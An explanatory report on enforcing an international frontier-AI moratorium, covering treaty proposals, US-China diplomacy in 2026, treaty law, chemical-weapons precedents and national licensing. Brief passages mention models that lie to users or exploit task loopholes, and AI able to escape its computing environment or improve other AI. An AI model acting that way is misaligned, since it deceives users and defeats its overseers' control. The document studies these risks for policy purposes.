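# Enforcing an international AI moratorium through national regulators, company oversight and treaty law

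## What the treaty would forbid and who would enforce it

A moratorium on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is a binding halt on developing AI above an agreed level. It lasts for a set time or until certain conditions are met. No such moratorium is in force. There are a few written proposals, mostly from research and campaign groups, and the United States and China have held a series of meetings that have so far led to talks about AI but no limits on it.

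The proposals aim at superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, and would mostly leave existing products alone. But a treaty cannot just ban superintelligence, because nobody knows in advance how much training would produce it. Drafters therefore base rules on the amount of computation used in training, which an inspector can count. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the total used in training gives a rough measure of a model's scale (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures a machine's speed). A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies, such as a licence requirement or a ban.

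*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and to require official approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would start below a level that companies had already reached. The European Union's AI Act, which is law, sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but developers who cross it may continue and only take on extra duties.

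### Why a halt, and why everywhere

An automated training process sets the billions of numerical weights that determine an AI model's behaviour, and nobody can read a goal off those weights or write one in by hand. Scher and colleagues base their case on this limitation. Developers already fail to stop their models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks and answering requests they ought to refuse. Controlling a system much more capable than its makers looks harder, and failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Several companies say they want to build such a system anyway, so Scher and colleagues call for a halt until someone has solved the problem.

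Scher and colleagues say these are intuitions that they do not fully defend. The numbers they cite are also opinions. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance intolerable, since governments impose strict precautions on nuclear plants against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny will not accept this argument and will notice the drawbacks, which they concede: lost benefits from better AI, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, the risk that inspections leak secrets, and some new openings for authoritarian power.

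Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects three more general reasons from the literature for acting internationally: the supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking on anyone requires cooperation abroad; harm from AI crosses borders; and competing states will be tempted to skimp on safety.

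Supporters of a treaty disagree about whether a national law can come before it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. That may well be true until China catches up. It would then have nobody left to copy, and the six-month estimate doesn't show whether it would push on alone.

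### A Narrow Path

Of the proposals, *A Narrow Path* relies most on national regulators and on companies themselves. The campaign group ControlAI published the plan, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, in 2024. It has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries adopt laws and institutions strong enough to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Phase 2, Flourishing, uses the time gained to develop a proper science of AI that people can control.

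The moratorium sits in Phase 0. Its main prohibitions cover:

- the development of superintelligence itself;
- AI systems that improve other AI systems, since such a loop could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to follow it;
- systems capable of escaping the computing environment in which their developers run them;
- systems whose behaviour is not bounded and predictable, with deployment allowed only after the developer has made a valid safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe);
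- models above a certain size that lack a licence.

Only the last of these is close to something an official can measure from outside the company. Deciding whether a system could escape, or whether a piece of research amounts to one AI improving another, requires judgement and access to what goes on inside the company. Much of the enforcement problem comes from these two requirements.

ControlAI's plan relies on national regulators, company oversight and an international treaty that sits above both. Each country would set up a regulator to license, inspect and punish AI developers, and give it "adequate independence from political decision-making". The regulator's powers would range from halting a training run to dissolving a company and auctioning its assets. Company oversight means the people and procedures meant to stop a firm from breaking the rules, including boards, safety committees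 and internal audit. The plan addresses cheating by governments mainly in Phase 1, after the treaty system is in place. In the opening years, it therefore depends heavily on national regulators doing their job even when their own governments would rather they did not.

### Three other divisions of the work

MIRI's draft starts with the two strongest states but relies much less on trusting them. The United States and China would found an Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could later admit other powers. A small council could change the rules more quickly, which matters because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation each year. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification, but the American and Chinese governments would each keep the right to check compliance by their own means, including their intelligence services.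 The draft would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think the scheme would work technically if states adopted it now, but they say the political will for it does not exist.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends but does not forecast, putting the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI takes over AI research and drives it ever faster. AI progress continues at a more ordinary pace, pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and reaches superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A is therefore a managed slowdown that includes a pause, and only partly a moratorium. There is no global regulator; each country regulates its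 own companies, and the other parties verify the results. To make verification possible, companies must publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while the centres that serve customers stay private.

That last requirement is close to the reverse of MIRI's restrictions on research, and it drew the sharpest criticism in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. One commenter argued that open publication would spread discoveries that might let someone build superintelligence on modest hardware, beyond the reach of any rule about data centres, and wanted to make spreading them a crime. One reply was that the plan does include serious attempts to slow the improvement of algorithms. Another was that silencing researchers would make it harder for the public to judge whether a safety case is any good. A third was that secrecy carries its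 own risk. If the two governments kept such discoveries secret but stationed staff in each other's laboratories, both would know how to build a superintelligence, and either could do so without telling the other. Who is right depends on whether a breakthrough would still need a giant, visible data centre. Openness helps the enforcers if so, but otherwise it helps the people they are trying to stop, and most of the chip-based checks fail as well.

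Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder measure, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Development above a compute threshold would stay legal but would require audits of the models and of the company's information security and governance. An international network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

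How often a conditional treaty would pause development depends on whether authorities must show that a model is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe, and the reviewed literature is split. The researcher Righetti wants tests persuasive enough that a model showing a dangerous capability would convince policymakers and the public to step in, which leaves the burden of proof with the authorities. Miotti and co-author Akash Wasil would make developers supply "affirmative evidence of safety". The UK's institute has said that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If developers had to prove safety with these evaluations, probably no model above the threshold could pass, and the treaty would become a moratorium without a vote for one. If authorities had to prove danger, the treaty might never stop any development.

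| Proposal | Who sets the rule | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* (ControlAI) | States, through a treaty and national law | Independent national regulators, with oversight bodies inside companies | National regulators |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | An Executive Council, at first the US and China | A technical body, plus each government's own intelligence | National authorities against offenders at home; the coalition against states, by sanctions or by disrupting a project |
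| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | The US and China by agreement, later other states | Each country at home; the other parties from outside | Each government at home; rival states can disable data centres built since the deal |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | States, through a treaty with a compute threshold | Auditors under a network of AI Safety Institutes | The network, by pausing development |

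### The chain of accountability

All four designs have to make a promise between governments govern engineers' daily work. A state first accepts a duty under the treaty. Its legislature then passes implementing legislation, the national law that places corresponding duties on companies and persons. A regulator applies that law to a particular company, and the company's managers apply it to a particular training run.

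Information has to follow the same route in reverse. Someone in the company notices that a run has gone over the limit and tells the safety committee. The company then reports to the regulator, the regulator to its government, and the government to the treaty body, the international organisation that the treaty sets up to receive reports, inspect and judge compliance. This whole sequence is the chain of accountability, in which company, regulator, state and treaty body must each answer to another for what they do.

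Reporting violations up the chain is less reliable than passing duties down it. The duties are legally binding, but the reports depend on people disclosing facts that may hurt them. A company that admits a breach could lose its licence. A regulator that passes the admission on has to explain why it missed the problem, and a government that forwards it to the treaty body admits a violation in front of its rivals. If any of them keeps quiet, everyone further up learns nothing unless they have another way of finding out.

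The designs differ a great deal in how many ways they give states to verify each other's compliance without relying on national regulators. The MIRI draft has the most, with spies, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and chip tracking, so the council would still have sources of information if a regulator stayed silent. Plan A relies on publication, which lets outsiders read about a company's research without asking an official for it. The conditional treaty provides for auditors who answer to an international network. *A Narrow Path*, at least during Phase 0, depends much more on reports by companies and national regulators, so a failure of domestic oversight would do more damage.

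The closest existing study of where such a chain would fail is a blog post written for a policy sprint run by Apart Research, an AI safety research group. The post red-teams Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path* (attacks the plan to find its weak points) in the context of Chinese politics. It identifies four ways the chain could fail. The national regulator may give in to the industry or political superiors it should be independent of, which is known as regulatory capture. Local officials may shield a laboratory that brings them growth and prestige. The laboratory may find technical ways around the limits, and its internal committees may be too weak to object. The national government may lose interest in the treaty once it can make its own advanced chips.

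The post's author thinks regulatory independence is unrealistic in a one-party state and recommends asking for competence and verifiability instead. The model is China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside national bodies inside Party-led ministries. The post is short and covers only China. Its evidence consists of analogies from fields such as air pollution and online retail, since no treaty halting AI development exists to study. The author concedes that the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle. Captured regulators and favored local employers also exist outside China.

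### Where diplomacy stands

Nearly all of this requires the consent of the United States and China, whose governments met three times in 2026 before December. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said that he and President Xi had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

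The September summit in Washington gave the talks two names. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council announced the same two things but wrote "AI" throughout; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews.com, compares the two texts. The difference in wording can mislead, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The dialogue therefore covers AI at large and has no special mandate to deal with superintelligence as the treaty proposals use the word.

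The channel is the more concrete of the two results, and some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts saw value in working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

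The leaders were further apart in public at Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. China's official account says Trump also called for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Washington had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting, which Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes as warm but as leaving the chip dispute unresolved.

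Two claims of agreement followed the Shenzhen summit, both from the American side. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a second-hand report of the interview, also says that Trump vowed not to allow strong regulation of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and to launch no major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that a week later neither side had explained how this would work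 in practice.

The two governments have agreed to talk and to open a line for incidents. According to the American account, they also share a principle about military decisions and want guardrails, which nobody has defined. They have not agreed to halt or slow the development of any AI model, and they have no compute threshold, inspections, treaty body or penalties. The dialogue's progress is hard to judge because the AsiaOne and EconoTimes accounts of Shenzhen mention no session of it, although the next one was due by November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce as unfinished business for that meeting.

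## How a treaty promise becomes national law

If the United States, China and others signed an AI moratorium, the treaty would create duties that those states owe to one another, with none addressed to AI companies. A company cannot join a treaty and, as a rule, cannot break one. There are exceptions. International criminal law binds individuals directly, so an officer can stand trial for war crimes even if national law allowed the conduct, and courts in some countries apply a clear treaty provision without waiting for a statute. But no international court can punish a company for training too large a model, so a state that wants its companies to stop has to order them to under its own law.

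Under Article 26 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 bars a state from using its own law to excuse a failure to perform, so the state is in breach even if its parliament votes down the bill that would carry out the moratorium or a court strikes the law down. Article 46 makes a narrow exception for consent that an official gave in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though its officials accept much of it as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law.

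A draft treaty shows most clearly how much national law a moratorium would need. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is written for many countries, whereas Scher and colleagues framed theirs as a deal between two. MIRI offers the draft as an illustration and admits that it has little expertise in international law. The limit is again 10²⁴ FLOP, and each party would promise not to train above it or permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. A government can keep its own training runs under the limit by giving orders to its agencies, but it needs a statute to restrict everyone else's.

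Besides imposing bans, the statute would have to give the state the powers it needs to meet its other treaty obligations. Before any smaller run that needs approval, the state must give the treaty body all the training code and supervised access to the data. Within 120 days it must move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (the Nvidia chip the draft uses as its unit) into declared facilities. Most of that code, data and hardware belongs to companies, so without a law the state would be promising things it has no right to hand over.

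### A laboratory the government did not know about

Suppose a private laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit, and its government finds out only afterwards. The state has broken the treaty if the training run counts as its own act. Otherwise, whether it has broken the treaty depends on what the government did to prevent the run.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001 whose acts count as a state's. Its articles on state responsibility are not a treaty, but international courts treat most of them as customary law. Four of them matter most for AI companies. They attribute conduct to the state when:

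- a state organ acts, such as a ministry, an army or a city government (Article 4);
- another body uses governmental powers that the law has given it, as a private firm would if the state hired it to license data centres (Article 5);
- a person or company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control (Article 8);
- the state afterwards acknowledges private conduct and adopts it as its own (Article 11).

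The laboratory's secret run fits none of these. According to the commission's commentary, even state ownership of a company is not enough. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, set a strict test for "control" in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels, but the court would not attribute the rebels' crimes to it without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which the crimes occurred. By that test, government grants, cheap electricity and a defence contract would not make the training run attributable to the state, but an order to carry it out would.

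A state might also become responsible for a company's training of a banned model if it decides to keep the finished model. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the militants' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and chosen to prolong it.

Even if the run remains a private act, the state can still be responsible for failing to prevent it. This is because states have a duty of due diligence, which requires a reasonable effort to stop others from doing harm or breaking a rule. In its 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the killings by Bosnian Serb forces to Serbia. But it held that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over those forces, should have known of the danger, and did nothing.

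To fulfil its duty, a state must enforce the law as well as pass it. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a riverside factory, the International Court of Justice held that diligence includes vigilance in enforcing the rules against private operators. In a 2011 advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can rise as knowledge improves. A state that had signed a treaty calling superintelligence a threat to all human life would find it hard to argue for a lenient standard.

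The government in the example will plead ignorance. Albania denied knowledge in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), after British warships struck mines in its waters. The court refused to presume that Albania knew of the mines merely because it controlled the area. But because Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, the court accepted circumstantial evidence and concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

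Whether the same inference would work for a data centre would depend largely on what the government had done to detect it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a thousand would need nearly five months for this run. They would draw one or two megawatts, little enough to go unnoticed in an ordinary commercial building. But a thousand chips is more than 60 times the size at which MIRI's draft requires a cluster to be in a declared facility. A government that kept a register and inspected the sites would have a decent defence if the laboratory had deceived it, but one that never set up the register would have a very weak defence.

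Drafters could prevent states from pleading ignorance by making the duty absolute, so that any prohibited training run on a state's territory would put that state in breach. MIRI's text may already do this for chips, since each party "shall ensure" that large clusters are in declared facilities, although the deep-sea mining opinion interpreted similar words as requiring only effort. An absolute duty makes breaches easier to judge and denies cheating states an excuse. But it also treats a deceived government like an accomplice, which gives that government a reason to hide what it finds. MIRI's rule on discovery seems better. It requires a state that discovers a run above the limit to halt it and report it to the treaty body, so a state that finds a run and stays silent commits a violation of its own.

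### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best working example of a treaty that reaches private industry through national law. Private firms own much of the chemical industry, and many of the substances the convention controls have peaceful uses, as AI chips do. Article VII requires each state to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and to back the ban with criminal law. The state must also apply that criminal law to its citizens abroad. It must designate a national authority to liaise with other states and the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and tell the OPCW which measures it has taken.

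The clause about citizens abroad covers people but not companies. That would be a serious gap in an AI treaty, because a company can rent a data centre in another country without moving anyone. Its engineers might face prosecution at home while the company did not.

States have been slow to pass the laws. According to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025), 130 of the 193 parties had legislation covering all of the "initial measures" on 31 July 2025. These are the minimum for a country with no chemical weapons and no plants it must declare: definitions, controls on chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, application to citizens abroad, a legal basis for regulations and a national authority. Another 36 parties had covered some of the measures, and 27 had reported no legislation. The number with full coverage was 107 in 2013, so it has grown by about two states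 a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 would need more than three decades.

Every state except Somalia has taken the easiest step, which is to set up a national authority responsible for the convention. At least 62 states therefore have an authority but not the full set of laws needed to carry the convention out. Some authorities don't know what laws their country has because other ministries don't tell them.

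The states report these figures themselves. The OPCW sent out a questionnaire, and 136 states replied. For those that didn't, it generally reused their earlier entries. Only nine of the 27 states without reported legislation answered. Some governments reported less complete laws than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The secretariat asks states about discrepancies and reviews their legal texts, and 159 states have sent it some or all of these texts. It cannot pass the laws for them, and some drafts have been stuck for years.

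For an AI moratorium, the raw count of countries with the required laws would probably overstate the problem at first and understate it later. Only a few countries have enough advanced chips for a prohibited run, and a missing law elsewhere does little harm until a laboratory moves there to exploit it. MIRI's draft would deny dangerous quantities of AI chips to states outside the treaty. Extending that rule to parties that had not yet passed the required laws would give their parliaments an incentive to act quickly, which the chemical treaty mostly lacks.

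Updating national law after a treaty changes is harder still. In 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention changed its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the change bound all of them from June 2020. Five years later, 82 states had implemented the change nationally and 12 were doing so. The other 99 either had not acted or had not told the OPCW. An AI treaty would need to be updated much faster to keep up with better algorithms. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty body could respond to an emergency by immediately lowering the threshold for thirty days, and a council would then decide whether to keep the change.

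A national statute can stay current with a treaty's thresholds if it refers to the treaty's list as amended instead of copying the numbers. Some states already regulate chemicals by referring directly to the convention's annex. This may not work in the United States. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as enforceable American law. The court said that letting an international body make law for the country would raise constitutional problems. Congress would probably have to give an American agency the power to adopt each new threshold.

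### Senate, courts and Congress

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can block one when all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by a vote of 48 to 51, and the United States has still not ratified it. Even routine treaties can be delayed for years. A tax treaty with Chile was signed in 2010 but took effect only in 2023.

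Even after the Senate consents to a treaty, companies may remain free to do what it prohibits. The police had never told José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, about his treaty right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court agreed that the country had an international obligation to carry out the judgment. But it held that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction was binding law in American courts, because the underlying treaties did not take effect as domestic law on their own and Congress had passed no statute to implement them. Texas executed Medellín that August. The International Court later found the United States in breach, consistent with Article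 27.

The UN Charter says each member "undertakes to comply" with the decisions of the International Court of Justice, and the Supreme Court read those words as a promise of future action by the political branches. MIRI's wording, in which each party "agrees to ban and prohibit" large training runs, looks like the same kind of promise. American lawyers also generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime without an act of Congress. A moratorium treaty the Senate approved would therefore bind the United States from the day it took effect, but American companies could lawfully continue large training runs until Congress passed a law banning them.

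The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998. The statute lets the president refuse an international inspection on national security grounds, a right that the convention does not give to any party. Legislators worried about commercial or military secrets could easily write the same exception into an AI law, which would let their government refuse inspections of the laboratories other states most wanted to see.

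Courts can also narrow a statute. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute, which defined a weapon broadly enough to cover almost any harmful use of a poison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover her conduct because Congress had not clearly indicated that it meant to reach purely local crimes. The majority avoided deciding whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack.

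A five-month training run on a thousand chips is unlike the neighbourhood quarrel in *Bond*, and Congress's power over interstate commerce would very likely cover it. *Bond* is a greater danger to a moratorium's less central provisions. MIRI's definition of a training run includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and searches made up of many smaller runs, and its draft also restricts some research. A judge who thought it absurd, or contrary to free speech, to prosecute someone for publishing an algorithm could read the law narrowly, as the Supreme Court read the chemical weapons law in *Bond*. Explicit numerical limits and a clear list of forbidden acts would make that less likely.

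Congress has shown little sign of passing such a law. An article on Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, reported that bills aimed at the most capable models had repeatedly stalled in committee, and that the administration's policy framework discouraged Congress from overseeing frontier development while seeking to override state laws. No frontier AI bill had become federal law by early December 2026.

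### Agreements that avoid the Senate vote

American presidents rarely use the treaty procedure. The blog post *Treaties Don't Exist* reports that 94% of the international agreements the United States completed between 1946 and 1999 took some other form. These forms differ in domestic procedure, but the Vienna Convention counts a written agreement between states as a treaty if international law governs it, whatever the parties call it.

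| Form | Approval in the United States | Binding between states? | Can it stop a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | Usually only after Congress passes a statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses of Congress, by an ordinary bill | Yes | Yes, if the bill contains the ban |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Yes | Only so far as existing law gives the president the power |
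| Political commitment | No formal approval | No | No |

A congressional-executive agreement suits a moratorium best, because one bill could both approve the deal and make prohibited training a crime. Congress used this route for arms control in 1972, when it approved the interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles by joint resolution. The votes are not easy to get, since ending debate on an ordinary bill has usually taken 60 senators, and the House must agree too. But Congress would have to pass a statute anyway, and with this route the president would not also need to find 67 senators to support a treaty.

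A president acting alone could impose a ban within days but would have to find the legal power in existing statutes. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Foreign governments would know that a later president could revoke a ban imposed the same way.

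Political commitments are quick to make but weaker still. In 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side's restraint depended on the other's. The two governments had negotiated the timing and setting of an announcement about something each already wanted to do. That can work for nuclear command, where a government gives orders to its own officers, but it is poorly suited to a moratorium, under which each government must impose losses on private companies because the other has promised to do the same.

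The public results of the 2026 summits also look like political commitments. Before the September dialogue, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote that nobody should expect the talks to produce an AI treaty. It urged both sides to use the talks to share their worries about losing control of AI models.

### The EU, the UK and China

The European Union can conclude treaties in fields where its members have given it power, and these treaties bind the EU's institutions and the member states. A moratorium would also affect national security, which remains the responsibility of each member, so all 27 might have to ratify it separately. The EU would then have to amend the AI Act, which sets a compute threshold but does not ban models above it. The members would have to pass their own laws for military systems, which the Act does not cover.

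In the United Kingdom, the government ratifies treaties after laying them before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can hold up ratification. A treaty creates no new rights or duties within the country until Parliament passes an act. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The act also requires a minister to report to both houses each year on how it is working, as the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* notes. An AI statute could easily include the same duty, which is light and gives Parliament a regular occasion to ask about enforcement.

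China's constitution leaves the ratification of important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, but does not settle what force a treaty has in Chinese courts. In practice, the authorities usually issue domestic laws or regulations to implement treaties. The State Council, China's cabinet, published rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Once the leadership has decided, passing a law will probably be easier than getting officials to apply it against a laboratory that the leadership favours.

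### What international lawyers propose

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from technology executives demand an international legal effort to regulate AI. Harold Koh, once the State Department's chief lawyer, has suggested an agreement on military AI modelled on the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. It would include a "last clear chance" principle, under which the person who gives final approval for an action can be held accountable for the result. The mine ban requires states that join to pass criminal penalties. But the United States, China and Russia never joined, and an AI moratorium without the United States and China would stop little AI development.

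Martin and Kelly (2026) give a reason to expect the United States and China to join a moratorium, arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each. If so, each government mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back too. A criminal statute provides some, because it is public and repealing it takes time and attracts notice. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they contend that states can constrain development and deployment in ways that allow for verification, reporting and independent audits. All three would need national law behind them, since a treaty by itself gives an auditor no right to enter a private company's building.

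*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad aims and institutions and leaves most details to later agreements. It proposes a hybrid with a wide scope and, where states already agree, specific obligations and mechanisms for carrying them out. Under the basic framework model, the ozone treaties moved quickly from a framework in 1985 to the Montreal Protocol's binding limits in 1987, but the Kyoto Protocol's targets took effect only in 2005, 13 years after the climate convention. States do not yet agree on a halt, so a moratorium would probably have to come in a later agreement, and every national legislature would then have to act again.

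A more unusual proposal is to build treaty compliance into AI systems. *Treaty-Following AI* describes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, that would follow their users' instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. States could commit themselves to the treaty by using only such agents, and might then need less intrusive monitoring of one another. The paper also discusses state responsibility for what the agents do, which the 2001 articles do not specifically address. If a laboratory's agents refused to write the code for a prohibited run, the laboratory would have to produce it another way. But the design works only if developers can make AI systems follow rules reliably, and Scher and colleagues want a moratorium because developers cannot do this.

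## What a national AI regulator would do

A law that halts AI development needs officials who can refuse companies permission, and ControlAI's plan gives that power to a national regulator. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the group's short brief for lawmakers, proposes turning the existing AI Safety Institutes, which mostly test models with the developers' consent, into independent regulators. They would issue separate licences to developers that train models, data centres that supply the computing power, and anyone who builds products on those models. No country has adopted the scheme.

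### Three licences

Developers would need a training licence from ControlAI's regulator for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the regulator could approve such runs. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of that level. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore be illegal under MIRI's draft but would not need a training licence from ControlAI's regulator.

The applicant must submit a detailed plan for reducing the model's risks, including a procedure for shutting it down if they become unacceptable. The plan must match the commitments leading AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when they agreed not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below preset limits. The regulator then decides largely on forecasts, because the model doesn't exist yet. Officials can check the planned amount of computation, the security of the site and the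 behaviour of smaller models. Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger model will improve at predicting text, but not which dangerous skills it will gain. ControlAI therefore also wants checks during and after development. Its brief does not specify which test results would make a developer lose its licence partway through a training run, though a statute would have to.

The compute licence would cover cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of a hundred H100 chips. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and make know-your-customer checks, like the identity checks banks make on new clients. The regulator would have firmer evidence here, including serial numbers, delivery records, and how many chips each customer rented and for how long. A provider could refuse to rent out enough chips for a very large run unless the customer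 showed a training licence, so a cheating developer would need a second company to cooperate.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly argues for tying national rules to computation, so that a government can be sure no company is carrying out a secret training run on its territory. The paper concedes that its proposals would be much less useful if algorithms improved a great deal or developers learned to spread training across many sites. A more immediate weakness is that some of the largest developers run their own data centres, and others rent from cloud companies that have invested in them. In both cases, the data centre's operator has little reason to object to the developer's training runs.

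The application licence is for developers who build on a licensed model. ControlAI's American edition of the brief would make them declare their product's purpose and economic sector, so that they couldn't get approval for one narrow use and then sell a general-purpose system. Approval would be automatic if the product was similar to an existing one and added no significant capability. Without that rule, the regulator would have too many applications to review, since a popular model can have millions of developers building on it. But officials would have to decide what counts as significant. Giving a model new tools or a longer memory can make it much more capable without any further training, and officials would need to compare tests from before and after the change to notice.

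An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds for all three licences, with advice from a scientific group, and could order the shutdown of a model or product. In the American edition, commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate would lead the agency, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority. Company fees could help fund the agency, as drug makers' fees do for the US Food and Drug Administration. The brief does not explain who would prevail if the board and the commissioners disagreed.

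### Bans at any size

The regulator would also enforce bans that apply below every threshold, including to developers too small to need a licence. *A Narrow Path* sets out these bans as its Phase 0 prohibitions, which cover superintelligence, AI that can break out of its environment, AI that improves AI, and systems without a safety case. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) proposed the same bans to the White House.

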